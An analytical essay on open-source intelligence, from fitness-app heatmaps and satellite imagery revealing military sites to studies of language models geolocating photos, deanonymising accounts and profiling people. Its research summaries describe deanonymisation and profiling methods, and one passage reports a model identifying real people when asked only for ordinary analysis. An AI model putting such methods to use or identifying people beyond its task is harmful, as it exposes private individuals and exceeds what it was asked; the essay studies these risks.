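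Press photographs of Iran's enrichment plant showed the president holding a carbon-fibre part from a newer type of centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, as Arms Control Wonk's *IR-2s on Display* (2008) pointed out. Jeffrey Lewis, who later led the Middlebury group, and Scott Kemp wrote captions for the New York Times, and readers of Lewis's blog helped identify what was in the photographs. An analyst in London called the pictures "intel to die for", according to Uskowi on Iran's *Iran Nuclear Program* (2008). Officials quoted by Reading the Pictures (2007) said that American intelligence analysts had reviewed photographs from an earlier media visit and concluded that Iran still had serious technical problems at the plant. The officials added that those photographs had not been decisive in dating the end of Iran's weapons programme.

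More than three years passed before anyone noticed the most revealing detail in the 2008 photographs. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, was studying Stuxnet, a malicious program that had damaged centrifuges by changing their speed. Part of its code dealt with centrifuges in groups of particular sizes, which fitted the way enrichment plants pipe centrifuges together in stages, with more in the middle stages than at either end. An Iranian official had let slip that Iran's arrangement had fifteen stages, and Alexander Glaser of Princeton had used that number to calculate its approximate shape, which closely matched the code. Langner then examined the control-room screens in one of the photographs, where rows of green dots represented centrifuges. The dots showed exactly the sequence in the code. In iTnews' *Stuxnet a 'perfect match' to Iran nuclear facility, photo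 reveals*, Langner says that neither the press staff nor the nuclear experts had realised what the screens showed.

A match across fifteen stages is very unlikely by chance, so this one signal had a far larger likelihood ratio than a traffic jam or a busy car park. It also revealed what the makers of Stuxnet had been targeting, which was their secret rather than Iran's. They evidently knew the plant's layout in detail, but nothing suggests they learned it from this photograph.

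Iran later began blurring the monitors in its videos, but not reliably. In 2025 a readable screen in a broadcast let the analyst Sam Lair see the air defences around Natanz. Breaking Defense's *Iran's air defenses around nuclear site more brittle than expected* (2025) considered whether the slip was deliberate. Lair doubted it, because people make mistakes and "sometimes redactors are bad at their jobs".

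### Strava and Polar

In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published an online map of its users' exercise. It combined location data from some 27 million people, according to DW's *Running app too revealing?* (2018), and showed popular routes as bright lines, without names. Cities were bright all over, but in Syria or Niger, where few local people used the app, the routes of soldiers jogging around a base's perimeter stood out as bright loops on a dark background.

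Nathan Ruser, a university student in Sydney, pointed this out in January 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that journalists then looked up bases they already knew in Iraq and Somalia, and went on to identify some that were not widely known. Checking known bases first was a sensible test, because if they glow on the map, an unexplained glow in a similar area is probably a base too. It could also be an aid agency's compound, since foreign aid workers run as well. The data ended in September 2017, so nobody could use the map to see who was at a base that day. But it showed where people usually ran and drove, which is enough to help somebody plan an attack.

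Strava had removed the names, which gave individual runners some protection but did not protect the base. By May 2018 the company had blurred the public version at street level, though registered users could still log in for more detail, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Strava Fitness App's Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations* (2018). The Pentagon had handed out thousands of Fitbits to combat obesity, and Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review of the rules on fitness devices.

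The fitness company Polar exposed individuals by putting every exercise that a user had shared since 2014 on one map on its website. Foeke Postma, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, describes how they could be identified in Help Net Security's *Fitness app Polar Flow reveals home addresses of soldiers, spies*. An investigator finds a military base, picks an exercise recorded there, opens the attached profile and looks at where else that person has exercised. Many people start and stop their trackers at home, so the tracks often lead to a house. The profile might supply a name and photograph, which the investigators checked against other information online.

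The Register's *Fitness app Polar even better at revealing secrets than Strava* (2018) reported that Bellingcat and the Dutch journalism site De Correspondent repeated this for more than 200 sensitive sites and found 6,460 people from 69 countries. Bellingcat's *After Strava, Polar is Revealing the Homes of Soldiers and Spies* (2018) lists intelligence agencies and nuclear weapons stores among the places where these people exercised. Polar suspended the map.

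In August 2018 the Pentagon banned its personnel from using location features in designated operational areas. The ban covered both private and official devices, though commanders could grant exceptions after assessing the risk. It was a reasonable response to the Strava map, which had mostly exposed deployments abroad. It did much less to address the exposure through Polar, because it did not cover, for example, an intelligence officer jogging from home in Virginia. The ban also relied on thousands of people remembering to turn off location features, and it did not apply to other countries' forces. French sailors later revealed submarine patrols and the position of an aircraft carrier by recording their runs on Strava.

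### What satellites and transponders can see

A commander can ban fitness watches on a base but can't stop commercial satellites from photographing it. By the late 2010s, outsiders could also track ships and aircraft through their transponders, which broadcast identity and position by radio to prevent collisions.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Optical satellites | Buildings, vehicles and digging, in pictures that a layperson can often read | Anything under cloud or a roof, most things at night, and whatever happens between passes |
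| Radar satellites | Metal objects and changes to the ground, through cloud and in darkness | Colour, and fine detail in the free images |
| Ship transponders | The identity, course and speed of most large merchant ships | Warships that do not broadcast, and crews who switch the device off or falsify its signal |
| Aircraft transponders | The identity, position and altitude of most airliners, updated about every second | Military flights that stay silent, and regions with no receiver in range |

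Satellite users face a trade-off between sharpness and coverage. The European Space Agency's free Sentinel-1 radar satellites imaged every spot in Europe every six days, according to The Economist's *Ukraine and Russia*, but the images were too grainy to show a single vehicle. Commercial satellites could show one, but only within a small area chosen in advance. Analysts therefore tended to look for changes in coarse images and then buy a sharp one. Governments can block such purchases through shutter control, the power to stop licensed companies from collecting or selling images of an area.

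### Missile silos in the Chinese desert

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, an incoming student at the Middlebury Institute, found 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the desert of western China. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) used images from Planet, a company whose many small satellites photograph most of the world's land every day. Searching the images by eye took weeks, according to *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021). CNN's Lendon described how Lewis and Eveleth compared new images from that week with those from the previous four months to see how the site had grown.

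Inflatable domes about 70 metres wide covered many of the holes. Shephard Media's *What's the reason behind China's ICBM silo building spree?* explains that the domes hid the details of construction. They also made the site easier to recognise, since little else in a desert looks like a regular grid of identical white domes. The grid was a signature, a pattern of traces that lets an observer recognise an activity. Once Eveleth had published it, others knew what to look for.

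Two more fields became public within seven weeks. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports that the Federation of American Scientists announced about 110 silos near Hami on 26 July, and that a US Air Force research institute disclosed at least 29 at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia on 12 August. Lee needed only free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites to identify the third field, because its layout resembled that of the known sites (*PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site*).

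Radar provided a partly independent check. ROLES, a research group at the University of Tokyo, used it to detect 75 of the 110 silos at Hami and suggested that builders had finished the other 35. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the radar had missed them.

None of this showed how many missiles China planned to install. China had used decoy silos before, and the United States once planned to shuffle its own missiles among a larger number of silos so that Soviet planners could not know which were full. The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) judged that China was clearly building the silos to be discovered. If so, Beijing did not much mind the discovery, and the case is weaker evidence that satellites defeat secrecy than it first appears. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* noted that,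 months later, China had neither confirmed nor denied what the sites were for. The Pentagon concluded in 2023 that at least some of the silos held missiles.

### A machine searches for missile sites

By 2017, software could do part of such a search. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) describes a University of Missouri test of such software on about 88,600 square kilometres of south-east China, slightly less than the area of Portugal. Surface-to-air missile sites suited the method because many have four to six launch pads in a ring round a command post, a shape easy to recognise from above.

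The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, on 94 Chinese missile sites outside the search area. Because there were so few sites, they flipped, rotated and shifted the pictures to make almost 900,000 training images. They then cut the search area into 19.7 million overlapping squares and kept the roughly 9,300 that the network classified as missile sites with at least 99% confidence. Many of these overlapped, so the researchers grouped neighbouring squares, which left about 2,100 places for people to check.

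Four novices who had never analysed satellite images went through these places in an average of 42 minutes. Three students with hundreds of hours of experience had searched the whole area without the network, taking an average of about 60 hours. The two groups were about equally accurate. Of the 16 real sites in the area, the students found between 12 and 15 and the novices between 11 and 15. No novice reported more than one false site.

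The 42 minutes was the time people spent searching, though SpaceNews gave it as the computer's search time. The network took about 13 hours to search a region the size of Portugal, after roughly a day of preparing and training it. It still saved a great deal of human labour, which was the scarce resource.

The network also depended heavily on those people. It had been 98.2% accurate on test images, but more than 99% of the places it proposed were false alarms because real sites were so rare. The list was missing only one real site. The network had detected it with near-certainty, but in only one square, and the grouping step discarded isolated detections as probable errors.

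A follow-up paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), reduced the false alarms by also looking for the components of a missile site. It used a better network that proposed only 354 places, including all 16 real sites. Other networks then checked each place for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles. An oval track may look like a missile site from above, but it is unlikely to have launchers parked on it. Combining the networks' results cut the errors by more than 85% without losing a real site.

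This kind of recognition is now routine. Satellite companies sell automatic detection of aircraft, ships and vehicles, and newer models can search for an object from an analyst's description, without a special set of training pictures. Detectors still struggle with unfamiliar designs. TWZ's *China Building SAM Sites That Allow Missiles To Be Fired* reports that satellite images from September 2025 show new Chinese air-defence sites near the Indian border where crews can fire missiles from inside covered bunkers. A detector trained on open launch pads would probably miss these sites until someone found the first few and retrained it.

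### The Russian columns of February 2022

Finding a fixed site of a known shape is much easier than working out what a moving army is about to do. Outsiders had watched the Russian build-up for months before the Middlebury students saw the traffic jam near Belgorod. In early December 2021 a Twitter user noticed new equipment in coarse Sentinel-1 images of Soloti, a base near the Ukrainian border. A sharper radar image from the company Capella Space then showed tents and vehicles at nearby Valuyki, on ground that had been mostly clear in October. DFRLab's *Russia continues to expand military presence near Ukraine border* (2021) presented the two findings together.

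Cloud hid much of the next stage from optical satellites, but The Economist used Sentinel-1 radar images to show how a large camp at Yelnya had changed between 23 January and 11 February. The images could not show where the troops had gone. Many Russian drivers film the road with dashboard cameras and post the videos, and volunteers used these clips to follow the 41st Combined Arms Army south towards the border.

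Moscow described the deployments as exercises and on 15 February announced that some units were going home. Five days later, most of the combat units at Soloti had left their camp, but RFE/RL's *Latest Satellite Photos Show New Russian Military Activity Near Ukraine* (2022) showed an armoured battalion heading south. On 21 February there were a new field hospital outside Belgorod and new deployments less than 20 kilometres from the border, according to RFE/RL's *Satellite Photos Show Bolstering Of Russian Forces And Supplies Around Ukraine*. Exercises can include field hospitals, but they do not as easily explain why units would leave their camps in February for open fields near a border without setting up new ones.

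The traffic jam appeared last, and VICE reported that it disappeared once it reached the border. Lewis thought the phones that produced it probably belonged to civilians held up by the column, in which case a ban on soldiers' phones would not have hidden the column. The invasion confirmed the students' interpretation within hours, and Google switched off live traffic data in Ukraine a few days later. The students had also heard weeks of public warnings from Washington, based on secret intelligence, that Russia might invade.

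People still did almost all of the interpretation by hand. To use a dashcam clip, a volunteer had to find it, match a junction or petrol station to a satellite image, and judge whether the same vehicles appeared in someone else's clip from the day before. The Missouri network could do none of this because it was trained to recognize only one shape from one angle.

Many of the people who did this work taught themselves. UNITED24 Media's *A Transparent Battlefield?* profiles Clément Molin, a French student who began following the war in 2022, at about sixteen, and learned to locate videos and read satellite images by copying others. By August 2025 Molin had mapped 3,200 Russian airstrikes from three months of fighting in the area between two Ukrainian towns.

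## 2023 to 2026: What language models can infer from public records

Unlike the missile-site detector of 2017, a language model can read posts, company filings and photographs of almost any kind. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger and colleagues (2021) suggested that future models might combine data to reveal a military strategy or a business secret. They labelled this an anticipated risk, meaning that nobody had yet observed it.

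Researchers had already documented that models can repeat private text from their training data. Inferring private facts is a separate problem with different remedies. A developer can try to remove a phone number from the training data, but this does not stop a model from working out a fact that nobody wrote down.

Researchers have since measured most of the steps such an inference would need, but mainly on private individuals. People can consent to a test and confirm the answers, which armies and companies rarely do.

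### Personal details from ordinary posts

In the first large test, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) asked models to infer personal details such as age, income, occupation and location from the comments of 520 Reddit profiles. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting to make a hook turn. That person is probably in Melbourne, where some junctions have hook turns, which drivers make by turning right from the left-hand lane.

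GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got about 85% of the details right with its first answer. The researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as human readers would and took 1/240 of the time. People had labelled the profiles by hand, so the test mostly measured whether a model could match a careful human reader. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, correctly concludes that models only speed up something people could already do. But the "practical obscurity" that the Supreme Court described in 1989 depended entirely on the work involved, so doing that work faster weakens it.

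### Where a photograph was taken

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately AI models could locate the kind of outdoor photograph people post casually. They used 525 pictures from around the world, excluding famous landmarks, metadata and other direct clues. Gemini-3-Flash, a fast and inexpensive Google model, placed 26% of them within a kilometre of the correct location and 58% within 25 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17% within a kilometre and 48% within 25 kilometres.

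The models could usually identify the right region from climate, vegetation and building density. To locate an image within a kilometre, they relied much more on small, distinctive local details. Soldiers trained to keep only obvious clues out of the frame may therefore still reveal their location.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports similar results for larger models on a small set of pictures. GPT-5 placed 20% of the pictures within a kilometre and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23%. On the pictures for which they gave a location, their median errors were about five and three kilometres respectively. All the pictures came from California, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurately the models would locate a road in eastern Ukraine.

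A system can also score well on a location test by recognising the photographer instead of the place. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, examined five standard collections of test photographs. In four, 56% to 98% of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data that specialised location systems learn from or search. Such a system can recognise the photographer's camera and habits, then copy the location of another picture by the same person.

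Jiang and colleagues removed those photographers' pictures from the reference data for one collection of street views. The share of pictures for which the leading specialised system named the right country fell from 74% to 47%. Removing the same number of pictures at random made almost no difference. General-purpose models, which use no reference pictures, then ranked highest. Gemini-3.8-Flash named the right country for 66% of the pictures and GPT-6.1-Sol for 58%. On holiday snaps and other pictures from the photo site Flickr, the two models placed 24% and 17% respectively within a kilometre of the true location.

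Recognising the photographer is a flaw in a benchmark, but it could help an intelligence service that has already located some of a soldier's pictures to locate the next one. It would not help with someone whose pictures the service had not located before.

### Names behind anonymous text

Removing names from records does not guarantee anonymity. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a specially written program could match anonymised Netflix film ratings to public ones. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with language models that had only general instructions in plain English. The model had to find one person among 1,000 from a few of that person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered.

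Given eight ratings, the old program and the models were all nearly perfect. Given only two, GPT-5 found the right person 79% of the time and the old program 56%. Claude 4.5 averaged 53% and varied widely between samples because it often left several candidates open. Two blurred film ratings were thus enough to raise the chance of finding the right person from 1 in 1,000 to 79%, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 3,800.

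Ko and colleagues also gave an agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, 40 of the anonymised search histories that AOL released in 2006. The agent identified 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. The researchers had chosen the 40 histories from about 1.6 million because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the result is weak evidence about the average user. In a separate set of 20 constructed cases, Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16, although it had been asked only for an ordinary analysis and not to identify anyone.

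Most anonymous writing is less structured than a list of ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web access a summary of each person's posts. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86.

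In a larger test, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When 99% of its claimed matches were right, their system found 45% of the accounts, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Most of the gain came from having a model compare the most likely candidates in detail, since a search by similarity alone found only 4.4%. A larger pool of accounts protected users only modestly, as the share found at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% when the pool grew from 1,000 accounts to 89,000.

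All 987 people had an account to find. A real searcher often doesn't know whether the target is in the pool at all, and then false matches pile up. If π is the share of targets who are in the pool, the share of claimed matches that are right is

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F).

Among targets in the pool, T is the share that the system matches correctly, and W is the share that it matches to the wrong account. Among targets not in the pool, F is the share for which it offers a match anyway. Suppose T is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%. If every target is in the pool, 99% of the matches are correct. If only one target in a hundred is in the pool, the figure drops to 31%, even though T, W and F are unchanged.

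Lermen and colleagues estimate, from tests on Reddit accounts, that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of those matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The test is too small to support this estimate. It included about 5,000 users who had no match, and the estimate holds only if the system proposed no match for any of them. Even no errors in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, at which only about 1.5% of the proposed matches would be correct.

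The people in these tests were not hiding either, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is easier to identify than most anonymous users. They also tried their agent on interviews about AI use that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. It correctly named 9 of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could confirm by hand.

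In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews in that collection, which also covers people in other jobs, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). The 33 scientists had all talked about their past research, which can often lead a searcher to a published paper, but most people's work doesn't leave that kind of record.

Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews from web pages about real people, so they would know the correct identity for each one. They tried 15 model set-ups, and the best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. All 822 had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, which probably explains much of the gap between 48% and 3.4%.

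Searching for the right person was harder than identifying them. Once that person appeared in a search result, the models made the identification in more than 88% of cases. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. Counting names can understate what a model has found, because some set-ups with instructions to protect privacy named nobody but had retrieved the right person in up to 62% of the interviews.

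For the six strongest set-ups with web search, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, but 89% to 97% of those the model marked as high-confidence were. A searcher could keep only the high-confidence names and have a short list that is mostly correct. But this filter does not work for every model. When Wen and Li turned off web search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash became more confident and less accurate, and the share of its most confident names that were right fell from 99% to 55%.

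### Profiles, their errors and their price

Once a searcher has a person's name, an AI agent can collect many other facts about that person. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that uses each new fact to plan its next search. They tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, giving it only each person's name and affiliation. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent collected 96 facts per person, of which 93% were correct. Human experts found 15 facts per person and made no mistakes.

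The experts took about 18 minutes per person and the agent took 21, so with that model the agent covered more but was not faster. With GPT-4o, the agent found 70 facts in only five minutes, but the model refused to work on 30% of the people. Ordinary chatbots with web search did far worse than the agent. Even GPT-4o, one of the most accurate, found only eight or nine facts without the agent's software.

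At 93% accuracy, each profile still contains about seven false statements. With GPT-4.1, the agent found slightly more facts, but only 79% were right, so about 21 per profile were false. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 21% in one category of personal information, where Gemini's was 98%.

Such errors compound when a conclusion depends on several facts. If each fact is 93% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that five facts are all right is 70%. At 79% accuracy, it is 31%. A false link can do more damage than a false detail, because everything the agent collects afterwards may be about somebody else.

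Chen and colleagues then asked 30 volunteers from a wider range of occupations to check what the agent had found about them. The volunteers confirmed 92% of the facts but only 70% of the web pages it had listed. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, the agent inferred a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed these inferences, none of which appeared in any single post. Most of the agent's findings were more mundane, such as prizes, jobs and online accounts, but a weekly routine is the kind of fact that helped expose French submarine patrols.

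Three of these studies give costs. Dividing them by the success rates gives a rough price for a correct answer:

| Task | Cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a photograph within a kilometre (Shi and colleagues) | $0.12 to $0.17 | about $0.70 |
| Naming the person behind an account (Lermen and colleagues) | $1 to $4 | $1.50 to $6 |
| Profiling a named person (Chen and colleagues) | under $3 | under 4 cents per fact |

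These prices don't include the cost of checking the results. For every photograph that a model places within a kilometre of its true location, it places three to five others further away, and the searcher has to work out which placements are accurate.

### Facts scattered through training data

The models in these tests mostly were given their evidence or searched for it. A model might also combine hints during training. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on thousands of statements about how far "City 50337" was from other cities, such as 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements said so.

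One distance puts the hidden city on a circle around the known one. A second distance narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually identifies the right one. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not copy the location of a nearby city. They also added small errors to the distances, in case the model had memorised the real ones.

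They did this for five hidden cities at once, then asked the model to name them. The prompt contained none of the distances and the model could not write out any reasoning, but it named the right city 56% of the time on average. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, again without letting the model write out its reasoning, it essentially failed, so it had evidently combined the distances during training.

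In another experiment, the researchers trained 24 copies of GPT-3.5 on single coin flips. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The researchers could tell from the models' answers which coin 22 of the 24 copies had learned from. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. But the results were unreliable, and they were poor when the model had to discover that its data came from two unnamed mathematical rules.

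Treutlein and colleagues thought then-current models probably could not do this with dangerous knowledge, where the hints are more complicated and scattered through masses of unrelated text. Later work has found more kinds of such inference but has not tested them on a real secret. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to interpret examples they are given later. It also cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that models can describe the behaviour their training teaches them.

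Deleting every statement of a secret from the training data may therefore not stop a model from learning it. An auditor might not notice, because this kind of inference leaves no search log or written reasoning to inspect.

### How much of a score is guessing

A model that gives the right answer may have found evidence for it or may have guessed. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, offers a way to separate the two. Take a list of questions about a target's private affairs, and a key with the true answers. For any reader, human or machine,

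Acc = L × RA + G.

- Acc is the accuracy, the share of all the questions that the reader answers correctly.
- L is the leakage rate, the share of questions whose answers the public record states or implies. It depends only on the record.
- RA is the reading accuracy, the share of those answerable questions that the reader gets right.
- G is lucky guessing, the correct answers to questions that the record does not settle, as a share of all the questions.

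Suppose there are 100 questions about a company, and its public record settles 30 of them:

| Case | L | RA | G | Acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bold reader answers everything | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 52% |
| A careful reader answers only what the record settles | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 | 27% |
| The bold reader returns after the company has removed 20 of the 30 facts | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 44% |

The bold reader gets 24 of the 30 answerable questions right and guesses correctly on 40% of the other 70. The careful reader reads better but scores about half as much. When the company removes two-thirds of what it was leaking, the bold reader's score falls by only eight points, because correct guesses replace some of the lost answers. A security officer who looked only at accuracy would think the clean-up had hardly worked.

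Al Ameen invented sixteen companies, each with private facts and an 18-month public record. The test put 128 questions about each company to six systems, and the answer key had 1,842 usable answers. Four of the systems were language models. The other two were versions of Al Ameen's own software, which uses rules and a small neural network and shows the evidence behind an answer when it has any.

For 56 of the 128 questions, no reader gave a correct answer about any company. For 19 of those 56, no reader attempted an answer. The 19 included who ultimately owns the company, how many months of cash it has left and which firm it is planning to buy. A rival would want these answers more than almost any others on the list. A better reader might be able to answer some of the 56, since adding the most recent reader reduced the number from 61.

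Giving the most common answer to each question, without reading anything, scored 479 out of 1,842. All four language models scored lower, between 55 and 212, because they were instructed to say when the evidence was insufficient. Al Ameen's software scored 512, but it labelled 465 of those answers as guesses, and 359 of the guesses amounted to "no". For most companies, "no" is the correct answer to questions such as whether an acquisition is pending or a regulator is investigating, and companies don't announce that no acquisition is pending. A correct guess of "no" therefore only repeats the prior odds, and no information has leaked.

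Such guesses tend to be wrong about companies that have something to hide. In one invented interview, a finance chief said that any growing firm is always thinking about its options and that there was nothing to announce. The software wrongly guessed that the company was not preparing to raise money.

Asking a model for quotations does not ensure that its evidence establishes its answer. Al Ameen had judges check, without seeing the answer key, whether the cited records established the models' answers. Among correct answers with accurate quotations, the evidence was sufficient for 65% from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 30% from Gemma 4, 27% from Mistral Medium 3.5 and 3% from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. One answer, for example, cited a sentence about the previous year's accounts as evidence that no fundraising was under way.

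The same models did much better when the facts were in the text. Al Ameen added 64 articles that stated 363 more facts in ordinary prose, and Gemini's correct answers rose from 55 to 254. Of the correct answers with accurate quotations, 90% now had sufficient evidence. In another test, which used 235 facts planted in news articles, the four models' reading accuracy ranged from 51% to 73%. The main limit in the original test was therefore how much the companies had revealed, since one pass over all sixteen cost only between 3 cents and $2.73, depending on the model.

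Facts about people are easier to guess than facts about companies. In a similar test on sixteen invented people, the most common answer was right 53% of the time. A system that infers personal traits has to beat this kind of guess before its score is evidence of leakage.

### Real companies and real secrets

Al Ameen also tested ways for companies to reword what they publish. Al Ameen developed the software on the same sixteen companies, so its scores on them are probably inflated. It recovered 80% of the planted facts when the articles followed a template, but only 16% when another model wrote up the same facts in unfamiliar styles. The studies of photographs and anonymous accounts used real data, but mostly about people who had published a lot about themselves.

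None of this tests the 2021 forecast directly. A direct test would have to check a model's inferences against the actual military plan or unreleased product, and those who hold that information have good reason not to publish it. Governments and companies may have run such tests in private. Several of the published studies used small, inexpensive models, so they are better evidence of what can be done at low cost than of the most that anyone can do.

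Personal facts are also easier to infer than plans. Someone's home town can leave traces in hundreds of posts over many years, whereas people may change a plan within a week or plant false traces of it. Wen and Li found that replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

Al Ameen tested the software on a real company, Apple, using 44 public documents about it. The software answered 10 of the 128 questions, and two answers were plainly wrong, including one that named Apple as its own main competitor. Nobody outside Apple could check all of the other eight.

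Technical records revealed more than the prose did. Companies often prove to an online supplier that they own a web domain by publishing a short code in the domain's public settings, and the code identifies the supplier. Together with the domain's email settings, these codes revealed 13 suppliers for Apple and 23 for the data-analysis company Palantir, none of which appeared in the text Al Ameen had collected about either company. Public logs also list the web addresses for which a company has obtained security certificates. One numbered series of Palantir addresses grew from 38 in October 2023 to 483 in August 2026, which Al Ameen interprets as growth in the number of Palantir's deployments. Reading the logs required only ordinary code, not a language model.

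## 2024 to 2026: Military operations watched with AI

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, a small Chinese company called MizarVision spent days posting labelled satellite pictures of the American forces gathering for the attack. The episode is the nearest thing so far to a public trial of AI on a real military operation, because events soon showed what the company had got right and what it had missed. MizarVision was founded in 2021 and is based in Hangzhou. It owns no satellites, and runs other companies' pictures, along with ship and aircraft tracking data, through software that recognises military equipment.

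The build-up itself was already public. On 28 January President Donald Trump had announced on social media that a "massive Armada" led by the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln was on its way to Iran, as EBU Spotlight's *U.S. Armada* records. MizarVision added details about what was deployed and where.

### What the company published

NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* states that the first large batch of pictures was "reportedly" published on 20 February. According to FlightGlobal, the company's X account first posted on 24 February. If the earlier date is right, the pictures probably first appeared on the Chinese network Weibo, where the company was already active.

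The later dates are more certain. They come from FlightGlobal, Ynet's *Find the F-22* and *New satellite images show US F-22 jets positioned on runway*, and *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*, by Australian Broadcasting Corporation reporters Zwartz and Calderwood (2026).

| Date | What the posts showed |
|---|---|
| 20 February (reportedly) | Aircraft arriving at Ovda in southern Israel, fighters in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, ships in the Arabian Sea |
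| 24 February | Patriot air-defence positions at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia |
| 26 February | The carrier Gerald R. Ford with aircraft on deck; the Abraham Lincoln meeting a supply ship off Oman; fighters, tankers and transports on the island of Diego Garcia; few aircraft left at Al Udeid in Qatar |
| 27 February | Eleven F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda, four of them on the runway; dozens of aircraft at Prince Sultan; no tankers left at Al Udeid |
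| 28 February | Patriot batteries around Al Udeid; a patrol aircraft's flight from Bahrain to the waters where the Lincoln was operating |
| By 1 March | Bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates |

The departure of refuelling aircraft from Al Udeid, just across the Gulf from Iran, may be the most telling signal. Many others were parked at Ben Gurion Airport near Tel Aviv at the time. Sending forces to a region can support a threat as well as an attack. A careful commander might move aircraft out of a base that Iran would probably hit in return even if no attack were planned, but the move makes more sense if an attack is really coming.

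The software counted six E-3 radar aircraft at Prince Sultan in one set of pictures and seven in another. One more may have landed, or the software may have miscounted. Nobody has published a test of how accurate the labels were.

A trained analyst can count the tankers in a sharp picture of an airfield without AI. The labels saved analysts that work and let untrained people understand the pictures. NDTV describes Mandarin labels marking aircraft types, air-defence systems and troop concentrations, each with its location. AI probably helped more by making it possible to cover more places at once, since a firm with fewer than 200 employees followed two carriers and bases in several countries during the same week.

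Aleena Saif Ullah, a scholar at the University of the Punjab, writes in Asia Times that such software cuts the time between a satellite's pass and finished intelligence from days to hours. This is plausible, since the University of Missouri's missile-site detector had greatly reduced the searching needed in 2017. But the Wall Street Journal could not verify MizarVision's claims, according to its report carried by To Vima.

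The company and its competitors also had reasons to exaggerate. Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou firm, announced that "there is no absolute 'stealth'" to AI and posted what it said was a recording of two American B-2 bomber crews talking to each other, which it later deleted. American officials quoted in *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, doubted that such firms could break into the bombers' communications.

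The same story quotes a person in China's private defence industry who knew MizarVision's platform. This person thought its advantage was using the data to follow American forces in particular, which Western firms do not usually do. But it had no real-time access to American satellites. That seriously limits its use for hitting an aircraft, which may have flown away before the picture appears, but matters much less for hitting a fuel depot.

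### Where the pictures came from

MizarVision told the South China Morning Post that it used both Western and Chinese commercial suppliers, and refused to say which had taken any given picture. The day before the war began, Hu Bo, who directs a maritime research centre at Peking University, was "100% sure" that the pictures had not come from Chinese satellites. Hu argued that published orbits showed no Chinese satellite in the right place at the right time, and that the pictures were sharper than Chinese satellites could manage (Pekingnology, 2026).

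The argument from orbits is stronger. NDTV reports that many satellites in China's Jilin-1 network can show details smaller than a metre, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, understood that MizarVision was buying a lot of Jilin imagery. In March, MizarVision boasted that Chinese satellites had photographed F-22s at an Israeli base for the first time. This contradicts Hu if the company was referring to the February pictures.

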